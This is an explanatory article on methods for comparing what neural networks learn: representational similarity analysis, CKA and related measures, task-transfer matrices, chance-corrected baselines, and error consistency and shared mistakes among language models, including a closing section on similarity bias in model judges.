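# Representational similarity analysis and task-transfer matrices: two ways to compare what neural networks have learned

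## Why networks are hard to compare, and what the two matrices record

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and task-transfer matrices are two methods for comparing what trained neural networks have learned. In RSA, a researcher feeds the same inputs to two networks and checks whether both place those inputs at similar relative distances from one another. A task-transfer matrix records how much training on each task in a collection changes performance on every other task. Researchers use these indirect methods because matching the neurons of one network to those of another works only in part. Measuring distances takes much less computation than measuring transfer, so it would be useful to predict transfer from distances, and the main question about the two methods is how well this works.

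### Layers, representations and tasks

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, and each output number is the activation of one neuron (many authors say "unit"). A layer's representation of an input is the full list of activations it produces for that input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, arranges these lists in a table with a row for each of N inputs and a column for each of the layer's D neurons. Each row is a point in a D-dimensional space. Each column records one neuron's activations over all the inputs, and most of the difficulty in comparing networks comes from the columns.

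A task is a rule that assigns a right answer to every input. *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018), a study of 26 computer-vision tasks, defines a task as a function from an image to an answer. For the depth task, the training data are pairs of an image and its depth map. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each neuron responds to the ones before it, until the outputs are close to the right answers. The last step from representation to answer is the readout, which is usually linear, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of activations.

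Two common ways to reuse a trained network are fine-tuning and linear probing. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (Dwivedi and Roig, 2019) describes the usual practice in vision, where engineers start from a network trained on a large labelled collection such as ImageNet and adjust some or all of its weights for the new task, because most tasks have too few labelled examples to train a large network from scratch. In linear probing, the researcher freezes the network's weights, collects its representations, and trains only a linear classifier on them to predict some property of the input or output. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains the property in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

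The probe is deliberately weak. The raw image already contains whatever a vision task needs, so a readout with enough capacity and data could solve the task from almost any representation, and its success would reveal little about the one being tested. Zamir and colleagues used a slightly stronger readout, a shallow convolutional network, but kept it small and trained it on 8 to 120 times less data than the original networks.

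### Why neurons do not match up

A block with one hidden layer computes W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are offsets, and φ is a fixed function applied to each neuron separately. Swapping the third and seventh rows of W₁, the matching entries of b₁, and the third and seventh columns of W₂ swaps the third and seventh hidden neurons but leaves every output unchanged. A hidden layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, all computing the same function, and nothing in training favours one over another. Two networks that start from different random weights will therefore end up with different orderings, and neuron 7 in one has no particular relation to neuron 7 in the other.

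Reordering one network's neurons is not enough to make them match another's. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starts, reaching accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over a large set of images. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at close to 1 and the worst at about 0.3. The fourth layer matched worst on average. Li and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. One network might use six neurons to cover the range of human faces where another uses five, so a strict one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth neuron with a nearly unrelated partner. In their account, different networks share the subspaces that groups of neurons span but not the individual directions within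 them.

Counts in language models are lower still. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models (a small language model from 2019) that differed in their random starts, and found that 1–5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs across models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neuron's best match in another model beat its best match in a randomly rotated copy of that model by a required margin. At the latest checkpoint examined, 11.3% of neurons passed with a margin of 0.4, about 5.7% with 0.5, and 2.4% with 0.6. Zeroing the neurons that passed disturbed the models' predictions far more than zeroing the others. Neuron matching thus finds something real, but even the loosest margin leaves nearly nine in ten neurons unmatched.

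Mixing is the other obstacle, and no reordering removes it. Where two linear maps follow each other with nothing in between, one can insert any invertible matrix A together with its inverse, since W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁). The function is unchanged, yet each intermediate number is now a blend of all the old ones. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, work out where the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, permits this:

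- Inside a feed-forward block with GPT-2's kind of activation function, only reordering preserves the function.
- Inside an attention head, the component that moves information between positions in the text, any invertible mixing will do, because only certain products of weight matrices affect the result.
- Along the main channel that connects the layers, rotations and reflections are allowed once one rewrites the normalisation step in a suitable form.

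Theus and colleagues then used these freedoms to align independently trained GPT-2 models. After alignment, they could blend the weights of two models in any proportion with little or no loss of performance, whereas blends of unaligned models usually perform much worse than either model. Much of the apparent difference between the models therefore came from the choice of coordinates.

Networks trained the same way may still learn different representations. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) compared groups of neurons by the subspaces they span, which ignores many differences in how features are mixed across neurons. They still found the same layers of identically built networks less similar than most researchers had assumed. This result is in tension with the shared subspaces of Li and colleagues. Whether two networks have learned the same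 thing evidently depends on how sameness is defined.

### Distances, outputs and the effect of training

One way around the problem is to compare distances. Reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting the space, or shifting every point by the same amount doesn't change the distance between any two inputs. The two networks can also have different numbers of neurons, because a distance is a single number whatever the dimension of the space. But general invertible mixing does change distances, so two networks that compute the same function can still differ on this measure.

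Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, showed that the idea works on small networks. They trained networks to sort light spectra into five colour categories, computed the distances between the hidden-layer activations for every pair of inputs, and correlated these distances between networks. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights correlated above 0.87. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden neurons had an average correlation of 0.934 when they received the same form of input. The average was only about 0.3 between networks that received the spectra in two quite different encodings, and Laakso and Cottrell attributed the low correlation to shorter training.

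Outputs are easier to compare because their columns have fixed meanings. If the fourth output is the score for "cat" in both networks, one can compare the two scores directly. Klabunde and colleagues point out that ignoring column order, which suits hidden layers, would be absurd for outputs because it would treat a network certain of "cat" and a network certain of "dog" as equivalent. They add that if the outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference. Matching outputs don't establish whether the representations match, since two networks can reach the same answers by different internal routes.

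The remaining option is to compare tasks by how well training on one transfers to another. A researcher trains a network on a source task, then trains a readout on top of it (or fine-tunes the whole network) for a target task, and measures performance on the target task. The researcher doesn't have to match neurons between networks, because the new training adapts to whatever coordinates the source network uses.

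### Three tables

The rows and columns of the dissimilarity matrix, or RDM, are both inputs, and each cell contains the distance between one network's representations of two inputs at one layer. Dwivedi and Roig, for instance, use 1 minus the correlation between the two lists of activations, which gives 0 for a perfect match and 2 for perfect opposites. The matrix is symmetric with zeros down the diagonal, so N inputs yield N(N−1)/2 separate numbers. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a neuroscience methods paper, the full matrix captures what information is available to any linear decoder, whereas a single linear probe tests for one property. The RSA score for two networks is the correlation between corresponding cells of their matrices.

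The task-transfer matrix has source tasks as rows and target tasks as columns. Each cell holds a transfer score, which is the change in performance on the target caused by training on the source, relative to a stated baseline such as a network with no source training.

A dissimilarity matrix and a transfer matrix are both square grids of numbers about similarity, but they can't be correlated directly because a cell in the first describes a pair of images and a cell in the second describes a pair of tasks. Dwivedi and Roig took 20 networks from the *Taskonomy* study, each trained on a different task, and ran the same 500 images through all of them. This gave 20 dissimilarity matrices of 500 by 500, each with 124,750 distinct distances. They then correlated every matrix with every other, which produced a single 20-by-20 table with tasks on both sides. This table, unlike the 500-by-500 matrices,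 has the right shape to compare with a transfer matrix.

| | Dissimilarity matrix | Table of RSA scores | Task-transfer matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows and columns | inputs by inputs | tasks by tasks | source tasks by target tasks |
| What a cell holds | distance between two inputs inside one network | correlation between two networks' dissimilarity matrices | change in target performance caused by source training |
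| Symmetric | yes | yes | not in general |
| Further training needed | none | none | at least one run per source–target pair |

The bottom row shows why RSA is appealing. A transfer matrix for 20 tasks has 380 off-diagonal cells, each requiring a training run, while the table of RSA scores requires only the 20 networks and some images. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, estimates that RSA reduces computation by orders of magnitude.

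The more important difference in the table is symmetry. An RSA score describes two networks as they are, and the similarity of A to B is by definition the similarity of B to A. Transfer describes the effect of further training, which can differ between A to B and B to A. Zamir and colleagues found that transfer worked better from surface normals (the direction in which each visible surface faces) to depth than from depth to normals, even though normals can be calculated from depth by taking derivatives. A symmetric table has to give both directions the same value, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

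Dwivedi and Roig acknowledge the asymmetry but argue that it doesn't affect rankings, because for any one target it is enough to order the candidate sources. This holds for one target at a time but can in principle fail across several. Suppose that among three tasks, B is the better source for A, C is the better source for B, and A is the better source for C. A symmetric score would then have to rate the pair AB above AC, AC above BC, and BC above AB, which is impossible. Whether real tasks form such loops has to be measured.

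### Origins

The idea of comparing distances grew out of a dispute in the philosophy of mind, which the supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts. Paul Churchland held that a concept is a position in the space of a brain's possible activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two brains share such a space, so positions in them cannot be compared. Laakso and Cottrell answered in 1998 that relative distances can be compared even when the spaces differ. Fodor and Lepore replied that two systems could arrange their concepts identically while the dimensions meant different things. Neuroscientists had a similar problem in practice when relating brain scans to computer models, because the models' units do not correspond to anything in the scans. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational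 similarity analysis*, proposed using dissimilarity matrices to compare the two and gave the method its name. Transfer matrices came from computer vision a decade later, and the 2020 survey calls the 2018 work of Zamir and colleagues the first large-scale empirical study of transfer between tasks. In 2019, Dwivedi and Roig applied RSA to the *Taskonomy* networks, which they describe as the first use of the method to relate tasks to one another.

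## Representational similarity analysis and related geometric measures

Computing an RSA score for two networks takes five steps:

1. Choose N inputs.
2. Run every input through both networks and record the activations at one layer of each, in a table with one row per input.
3. Choose a distance between rows.
4. Compute the distance between every pair of rows within each table, which fills the two dissimilarity matrices.
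5. List the cells above the diagonal of each matrix in the same order, and correlate the two lists.

The last step, correlating the two matrices, leaves out their diagonals because the zeros there would raise the correlation regardless of what the networks had learned. One of the matrices can also come from a hypothesis about which inputs should lie close together.

The similarity score depends on the choice of inputs and layers. Two networks may represent animals similarly but rooms differently, and a set of animal photographs won't reveal the difference. Inputs that fall into a few well-separated groups can easily produce a high score, since any two networks that separate the groups will place mostly the same pairs of inputs far apart. The choice of layer matters because the arrangement of the same inputs changes from one layer to the next.

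Euclidean distance, or straight-line distance, depends on both the pattern and the strength of a layer's response. Correlation distance, which Dwivedi and Roig used, first removes each row's mean and spread, so that only the pattern across neurons matters. This helps when overall strength is irrelevant to the comparison, but it can mislead for inputs that hardly activate the layer. If the rows for two such inputs contain little except noise, their correlation is about 0 and their correlation distance about 1, even though the rows are nearly identical.

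Pearson's correlation between the two sets of distances is highest when they fall on a straight line. A rank correlation such as Spearman's reaches its highest value as long as both networks put the pairs of inputs in the same order. The standard p-value is invalid for either one because each input contributes to N − 1 cells, so the cells are not independent.

### A rotated square

Suppose network 1 has two neurons and represents four inputs as the corners of a square. Network 2 rotates the square by 45 degrees and doubles it.

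| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1) | (0, 2.83) |
| b | (1, −1) | (2.83, 0) |
| c | (−1, −1) | (0, −2.83) |
| d | (−1, 1) | (−2.83, 0) |

In network 1, the squared distance is 4 between neighbouring corners and 8 between opposite ones. In network 2, they are 16 and 32. Taking the pairs in the order ab, ac, ad, bc, bd, cd, the upper triangles are (4, 8, 4, 4, 8, 4) and (16, 32, 16, 16, 32, 16). The second list is four times the first, so the RSA score is 1. But no neuron in one network matches a neuron in the other, because every pairing gives a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 over the four inputs.

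Correlation distance fails on this example. Input a gives both neurons of network 1 the same activation, so the row for a has no spread and the correlation is undefined. In network 2 the correlation distance between a and d is 0, although the two points lie 4 apart. The problem is extreme with two neurons but also arises with more, because correlation distance subtracts the average over neurons, and rotating the space changes that average. RSA is therefore unaffected by rotation only when it uses a distance that rotation doesn't change, such as Euclidean distance.

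Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, proved that two networks have the same matrix of inner products between inputs exactly when both are rotated or reflected copies of one shared representation. They then tested how closely 40 trained image classifiers fit this description. On each of two datasets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), they used ten small convolutional networks and ten larger ResNet-18 networks. For the last layer of the small networks, a single shared representation, rotated separately for each network, explained 91% of the variance on unseen images for CIFAR-10 and 89% for CIFAR-100. It explained less in the early layers and in ResNet-18, so rotation accounts for most of the difference between networks only in some cases.

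### Three related measures

Let X and Y be the two activation tables after subtracting each column's mean, and let ‖A‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA is also the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the two tables of inner products between inputs, when each table is written as one long list. For the square, the numerator and denominator are both 128, so CKA is 1.

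RSA and CKA start from the same information, because a matrix of squared distances can be converted to XXᵀ by subtracting the row and column means, adding back the overall mean and multiplying by −½. RSA subtracts one overall mean and drops the diagonal, while CKA subtracts row and column means and keeps the diagonal. CKA can't fall below 0, but an RSA score can reach −1 when two networks arrange the inputs in opposite ways.

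The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart the points remain after the best rotation or reflection Q:

d² = min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …).

The numbers s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of XᵀY. Each measures how strongly the two networks vary together along a matched pair of directions. For the square, d² = 8 + 32 − 2(8 + 8) = 8. The distance is nonzero because network 2's square has sides twice as long as network 1's. Scaling each table to norm 1 first makes the distance 0.

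*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark that follows the categories in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, includes a measure that applies the best rotation and then averages the cosines between matching inputs. Another subtracts one similarity matrix from the other and takes the size of the difference. Such a measure would count the two squares as different if it used their raw inner products. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) converts the Procrustes distance to an angle whose cosine is (s₁ + s₂ + …)/(‖X‖ ‖Y‖). The cosine ranges from 0 to 1 and is easier to compare with CKA than the distance is.

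Canonical correlation analysis looks for one direction in each network such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The resulting correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of

(XᵀX)^(−½) XᵀY (YᵀY)^(−½).

The outer factors cancel all differences in variance between directions. For the square, both correlations are 1. But every correlation is 1 whenever one of the networks has at least N − 1 linearly independent neurons, since some weighted sum of those neurons can then reproduce any pattern over the N inputs. With 1,000 images and a layer of 2,048 neurons, the method may be unable to distinguish any two networks. A common variant, SVCCA, therefore keeps only the directions of highest variance before computing correlations.

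The table below shows which changes to one network's activations leave each score the same.

| Change to one network | RSA, Euclidean distance | RSA, correlation distance | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | Canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons | same | same | same | same | same |
| Rotate or reflect the space | same | differs | same | same | same |
| Add one fixed list of numbers to every row | same | differs | same | same | same |
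| Multiply all activations by one positive number | same | same | same | same only after normalising | same |
| Multiply each row by its own positive number | differs | same | differs | differs | differs |
| Rescale neurons separately, or mix them by any invertible map | differs | differs | differs | differs | same |

These measures treat the layer as a flat space and compare straight-line geometry within it. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) object that rolling up a flat sheet leaves distances along its surface unchanged, yet the flat and rolled sheets are very dissimilar under Procrustes and CKA. In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, they propose comparing distances along the surface instead.

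### How the measures relate to one another

CKA also equals (s₁² + s₂² + …)/(‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of XᵀY. The Procrustes score sums the same values without squaring them, so CKA gives more weight to the strongest shared directions. Suppose the activations of two networks each vary along eleven perpendicular directions, with variance 100 along the first and 1 along each of the others. Their activations match perfectly along the first direction and are unrelated along the other ten. CKA is then 10,000/10,010, or 0.999. The normalised Procrustes score is 100/110, or 0.91, and the average squared canonical correlation is 1/11, or 0.09.

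A single outlying input can have the same effect if both networks place it far from all the rest, because it creates a high-variance direction on which they agree. Repeating the analysis without that input reveals the problem. Using a rank correlation in RSA also limits the effect, because the outlier affects only 2/N of the cells and ranking caps how large their values can be.

Brain data show a milder version of this weighting. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain regions with models using both CKA and RSA. CKA raised the scores of a higher visual area relative to early visual cortex, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant directions. The two sets of scores still correlated at 0.91 across regions.

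Linear CKA and canonical correlation are the two extremes of one family of measures. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which introduced CKA for comparing neural networks, considers a form of canonical correlation that weights each direction by λ/(λ + κ), where λ measures the variance along that direction and κ is a constant the researcher sets. At κ = 0 every direction counts equally, as in ordinary canonical correlation. As κ grows, the weights become proportional to λ and the score approaches linear CKA. The paper recommends against intermediate values for exploratory work, because choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and makes the result depend on the number of inputs.

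Ridge regression is more permissive than CKA or Procrustes. It predicts one network's activations from the other's using a linear map with a penalty on large weights, and its score, R², is the share of variance it predicts. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that near-perfect linear CKA guarantees both a good Procrustes fit and good ridge prediction. When the inner-product matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ are scaled to norm 1, the squared difference between them is 2(1 − CKA), so a CKA near 1 makes them nearly equal. Two activation tables with nearly equal inner products must nearly coincide after a rotation and a change of scale. The regression can use that rotation and scaling as its linear map, so the best linear prediction is at least as good.

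CKA must be very close to 1 for the general bound to guarantee that little variance is unexplained. The bound is proportional to the square root of 1 − CKA, with a constant that grows with the number of directions in which the two matrices differ. In the eleven-direction example, a CKA of 0.999 guarantees that at most 18% of the variance is unexplained, and the actual figure is 9%. With the same constants, a CKA of 0.9 would give a bound above 100%, which is too loose to be informative.

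Two networks can have low CKA even when each predicts the other perfectly by a linear map. Suppose one network holds M copies of one feature and one copy of a second, unrelated feature with equal variance, while the other network holds one copy of the first and M of the second. If the outgoing weights are divided among the copies, both networks compute the same function, and each still linearly predicts the other perfectly. Yet their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100. Raw RSA is also sensitive to copying. Yamins and Nayebi propose counting each distinct feature once before comparing, and prove that the corrected RSA and CKA scores both reach 1 when two suitably minimal networks match linearly on both sides of a nonlinear layer.

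The measures agree moderately. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2024 comparison by Soni and colleagues across a collection of models, in which ridge regression scores correlated with RSA at 0.73 and with CKA at 0.67, and RSA correlated with CKA at 0.64. Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. Bo and colleagues found in 2024 that RSA and CKA track networks' behaviour better than ridge regression does. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the collection in that study mixed trained networks with random ones, and they predict that ridge regression will do better than RSA and CKA among networks that all perform a hard task well.

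### Chance similarity and the choice of inputs

The rotated square got a perfect score, but with only four inputs that is weak evidence. If we shuffle the rows of network 2, any remaining agreement is accidental. Of the 24 possible orders, 8 keep opposite corners opposite and still give a CKA of 1. The other 16 give 0.5, so the average is 0.67. RSA also gives 1 for the first 8 orders, but it gives −0.5 for the other 16, so its average is 0.

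When one network's rows are shuffled at random, CKA still has a positive average because it includes the diagonal of XXᵀ, whose entries are squared distances from the centre and stay positive in any row order. The average over all shuffles is √(p q)/(N − 1), where N is the number of inputs and p and q are the effective numbers of directions in the two networks. Each effective number is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. With 500 equally active directions in each network and 1,001 inputs, unrelated networks would average 0.5.

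In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) make this their main criticism of earlier comparisons. They show that for independent random activations, chance similarity grows with the ratio of neurons to inputs, so width alone makes models look more alike. They count RSA among the measures with this bias. For RSA as described here, the average over shuffles is always exactly 0 because the correlation subtracts the mean of the cells, but individual shuffles can still score high.

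High individual scores matter because researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper networks have more opportunities for a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues bound the expected inflation by a term that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. The growth is slow, but it favours deeper models in every comparison.

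One remedy is to correct the formula. Murphy and colleagues in 2024 and Chun and colleagues in 2025 proposed debiased versions of CKA, and the usual way of removing the bias is to leave out the diagonal and adjust the remaining terms. Such corrections apply only to the measure they were designed for and don't address the search over layers. The permutation method of Gröger and colleagues works with any measure:

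- Shuffle the rows of one network K times and recompute the score s each time.
- Pool the K shuffled scores with the observed one and find the threshold τ at a chosen quantile, such as the 95th percentile.
- Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.
- For a p-value, add 1 to the number of shuffled scores at or above the observed one and divide by K + 1.

If the researcher searched over layers, they must apply each shuffle to all layers at once and record the best pair each time, so that the baseline includes the same search. The correction can reverse a ranking. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.33.

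A permutation baseline can't correct for the choice of inputs. Two networks may both preserve pixel-level similarities between images, and shuffling destroys this inherited structure along with anything the networks learned. Gröger and colleagues cite a regression method by Cui and colleagues (2022) that removes the effect of shared input statistics from RSA and CKA. Scoring untrained copies of the networks gives another useful baseline, because Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks often predict brain responses well above chance. Researchers should also repeat the comparison on several input sets, since a score applies only to the inputs used.

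### Do networks converge as they improve?

These corrections matter most for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when one processes images and the other text. Their evidence was that similarity scores rise with capability. But more capable networks are usually also wider and deeper, so the rise could come from chance similarity.

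When Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with their baseline, the upward trend in measures that use all pairwise relations, such as CKA, largely disappeared. A trend remained in mutual nearest neighbours, which is the average share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. Its chance level is k/(N − 1) at any width, so it was already less biased. The distances between neighbours did not converge. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks come to agree on which inputs are close to one another, but not on how close.

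In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that this comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network they found the minimum spanning tree, the N − 1 links that connect all N inputs with the least total length, and then counted the links that two networks share. With the same permutation baseline, this overlap also rises with capability, so they conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

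The spanning tree reflects global structure less than this suggests. When all distances differ, the link from each input to its nearest neighbour belongs to the tree, and these links make up at least half of it. Agreement about nearest neighbours alone could therefore raise the score considerably.

You and colleagues then required the lengths of shared links to agree as well. As they tightened this requirement, similarity fell and the trend with capability flattened at both scales. They weighted each shared link by exp(−|difference in log distance|/τ), with τ set to 1, 0.01 or 0.0001. A 10% mismatch in distance leaves a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1 and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. Even the middle setting therefore requires agreement to about 1%, which independently trained networks would probably not reach. The loss of the trend in calibrated CKA is stronger evidence against convergence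 of distances. RSA also compares distances over all pairs, so a rise in raw RSA scores with model size would need the same calibration before it could be taken as convergence.

### What makes two networks similar

One explanation for similarity is that a hard task can be solved in only a few ways. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of this for networks without redundant neurons. Apart from a negligible set of exceptions, if two such networks match up to a linear map at a late layer, their earlier layers also match, even neuron by neuron up to rescaling. It is not known whether real training produces such networks, but the low rates of neuron matching in GPT-2 models suggest that ordinary networks are some way from this ideal.

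Experiments can test directly what makes networks similar by varying what two networks share. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks of the same design and measured their CKA. They first varied the fraction of training examples that the two networks shared, keeping the task and the amount of data fixed. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a line fitted to the scores rises from 0.45 with no examples shared to 0.57 with all examples shared. For small language models trained on Shakespeare, it rises from 0.80 to 0.87. Sharing examples therefore raises similarity, but most of the measured similarity is present even when the networks share none.

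Li, Vu and colleagues next varied how many classes the two networks had in common, which also changes how much data they share. CKA usually rose with the overlap, but for networks trained on CIFAR-100, whether it rose or fell depended on the test images. Between no overlap and full overlap, the fitted score fell by 0.11 on CIFAR-100 images but rose by 0.29 and 0.24 on two unfamiliar collections of digit images. They attribute the fall to a wider spread of features in networks with more shared classes. That explanation is doubtful, because linear CKA doesn't change when all activations grow by the same factor.

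A third experiment kept the images the same and changed only the labels. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, and the fitted CKA was about 0.01. At the middle level, each network learned two attributes, one of which they shared, and the CKA was about 0.33. At the highest level, both learned shape, digit and colour, and the CKA was about 0.65. Networks trained on the same images can therefore have a CKA near zero if they learn different tasks.

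The number of classes also rose in this experiment, from 8 and 10 at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. According to Yamins and Nayebi, a harder task should by itself make networks more alike, so part of the rise in similarity may reflect difficulty rather than overlap. A control in which both networks learn only the shape would separate these two effects.

Li, Vu and colleagues also compared the causes by computing the mutual information between overlap and CKA. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both varied together. They take this as evidence that the combination has the strongest effect, but mutual information measures how well overlap predicts CKA, not how much CKA changes with overlap. The figures also come from different datasets, and all the networks were small.

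## Comparing networks by their outputs and by joining their layers

The geometric measures depend on a network's activations, not its answers. Researchers usually compare answers by accuracy, but equal accuracy doesn't show that two models have learned the same thing. Two models that each get 80 of 100 questions right may fail on the same 20, so that neither gets anything right that the other gets wrong. They may also fail on two separate sets of 20, so that at least one of them is right on every question. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the models' answers to individual questions.

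### Error consistency

The simplest item-by-item score is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. Two models with 80% accuracy can agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8² = 64% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2² = 4%, so they agree on 68% by chance. For two models with 95% accuracy, chance agreement is 90.5%. An observed agreement of 90% therefore means that the models share many errors if their accuracy is 80%, but no more than expected by chance if it is 95%.

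*Beyond accuracy* (2020), a paper by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, introduced a corrected score called error consistency to compare image classifiers with people:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). A κ of 0 means the models share as many errors as independent models would, 1 means they fail on the same items, and a negative value means they share fewer errors than independent models would. If the two 80% models agree on 90 of 100 questions, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69. Both are wrong on 15 questions, compared with an expected 4 if their errors were independent.

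*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two models have equal accuracy, κ is the share of items on which one model would have to copy the other's result, assuming independent results on the rest. Here κ is 0.69, so copying on 69% of items and agreeing by chance on 68% of the remaining 31% gives the observed 90% agreement.

Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. Suppose one model is 95% accurate and the other 60%. Even if the weaker model fails on every item the stronger one misses, they are both right or both wrong on only 65% of items. The agreement expected by chance is 59%, so κ can't exceed 0.15. A low κ between a strong and a weak model may therefore reflect only the gap in accuracy.

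The score is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. They also reanalysed two benchmarks that compare vision models with people. The gap between people and models remained, but many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

### Shared mistakes in language models

Error consistency records only whether each answer is right. Two models that miss the same half of a test get a κ of 1 even if they never choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three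 wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

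Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of the people who miss a question choose the same option, two of them will match about half the time even if they learned nothing from each other. Agreement above the random baseline shows that models tend to make the same mistakes, but some of it may come from how the questions are written.

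Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the correction for accuracy with the distinction between wrong answers. Their score, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), has the same form as error consistency but defines its two terms differently:

- The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities over the options, averaged over all questions.
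- The expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the right option and k is the number of options.

Suppose the two 80% models answer four-option questions with full confidence. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653. CAPA is 0.71 if they choose the same wrong option on all 15 questions that both miss and 0.28 if they never do, while error consistency is 0.69 in both cases.

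A drawback of using probabilities is that CAPA depends on how confident the models are as well as on whether they agree. Two identical copies of a model that always assigns 50% to each of two options have a CAPA of 0, since answers drawn from them would match only half the time.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. More accurate models may also be more confident, and higher confidence alone could raise CAPA, but Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures. Kim and colleagues measured how often models' wrong answers matched, which doesn't depend on probabilities, and this also rose with accuracy.

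Mistakes in the answer keys could produce some of the same pattern. If the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the true answer and appear to share an error. As a model's real errors became rarer, such questions would also make up a larger share of its apparent errors. Rechecking the questions that most of the best models miss would show how much of the pattern comes from mistakes in the keys.

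Shared errors have practical effects when one model grades or teaches another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers to 8,707 questions without access to the right answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity as measured by CAPA. Accuracy explains part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for it. Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model gained more when the two were less similar before training, presumably because a similar teacher has less to add. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap.

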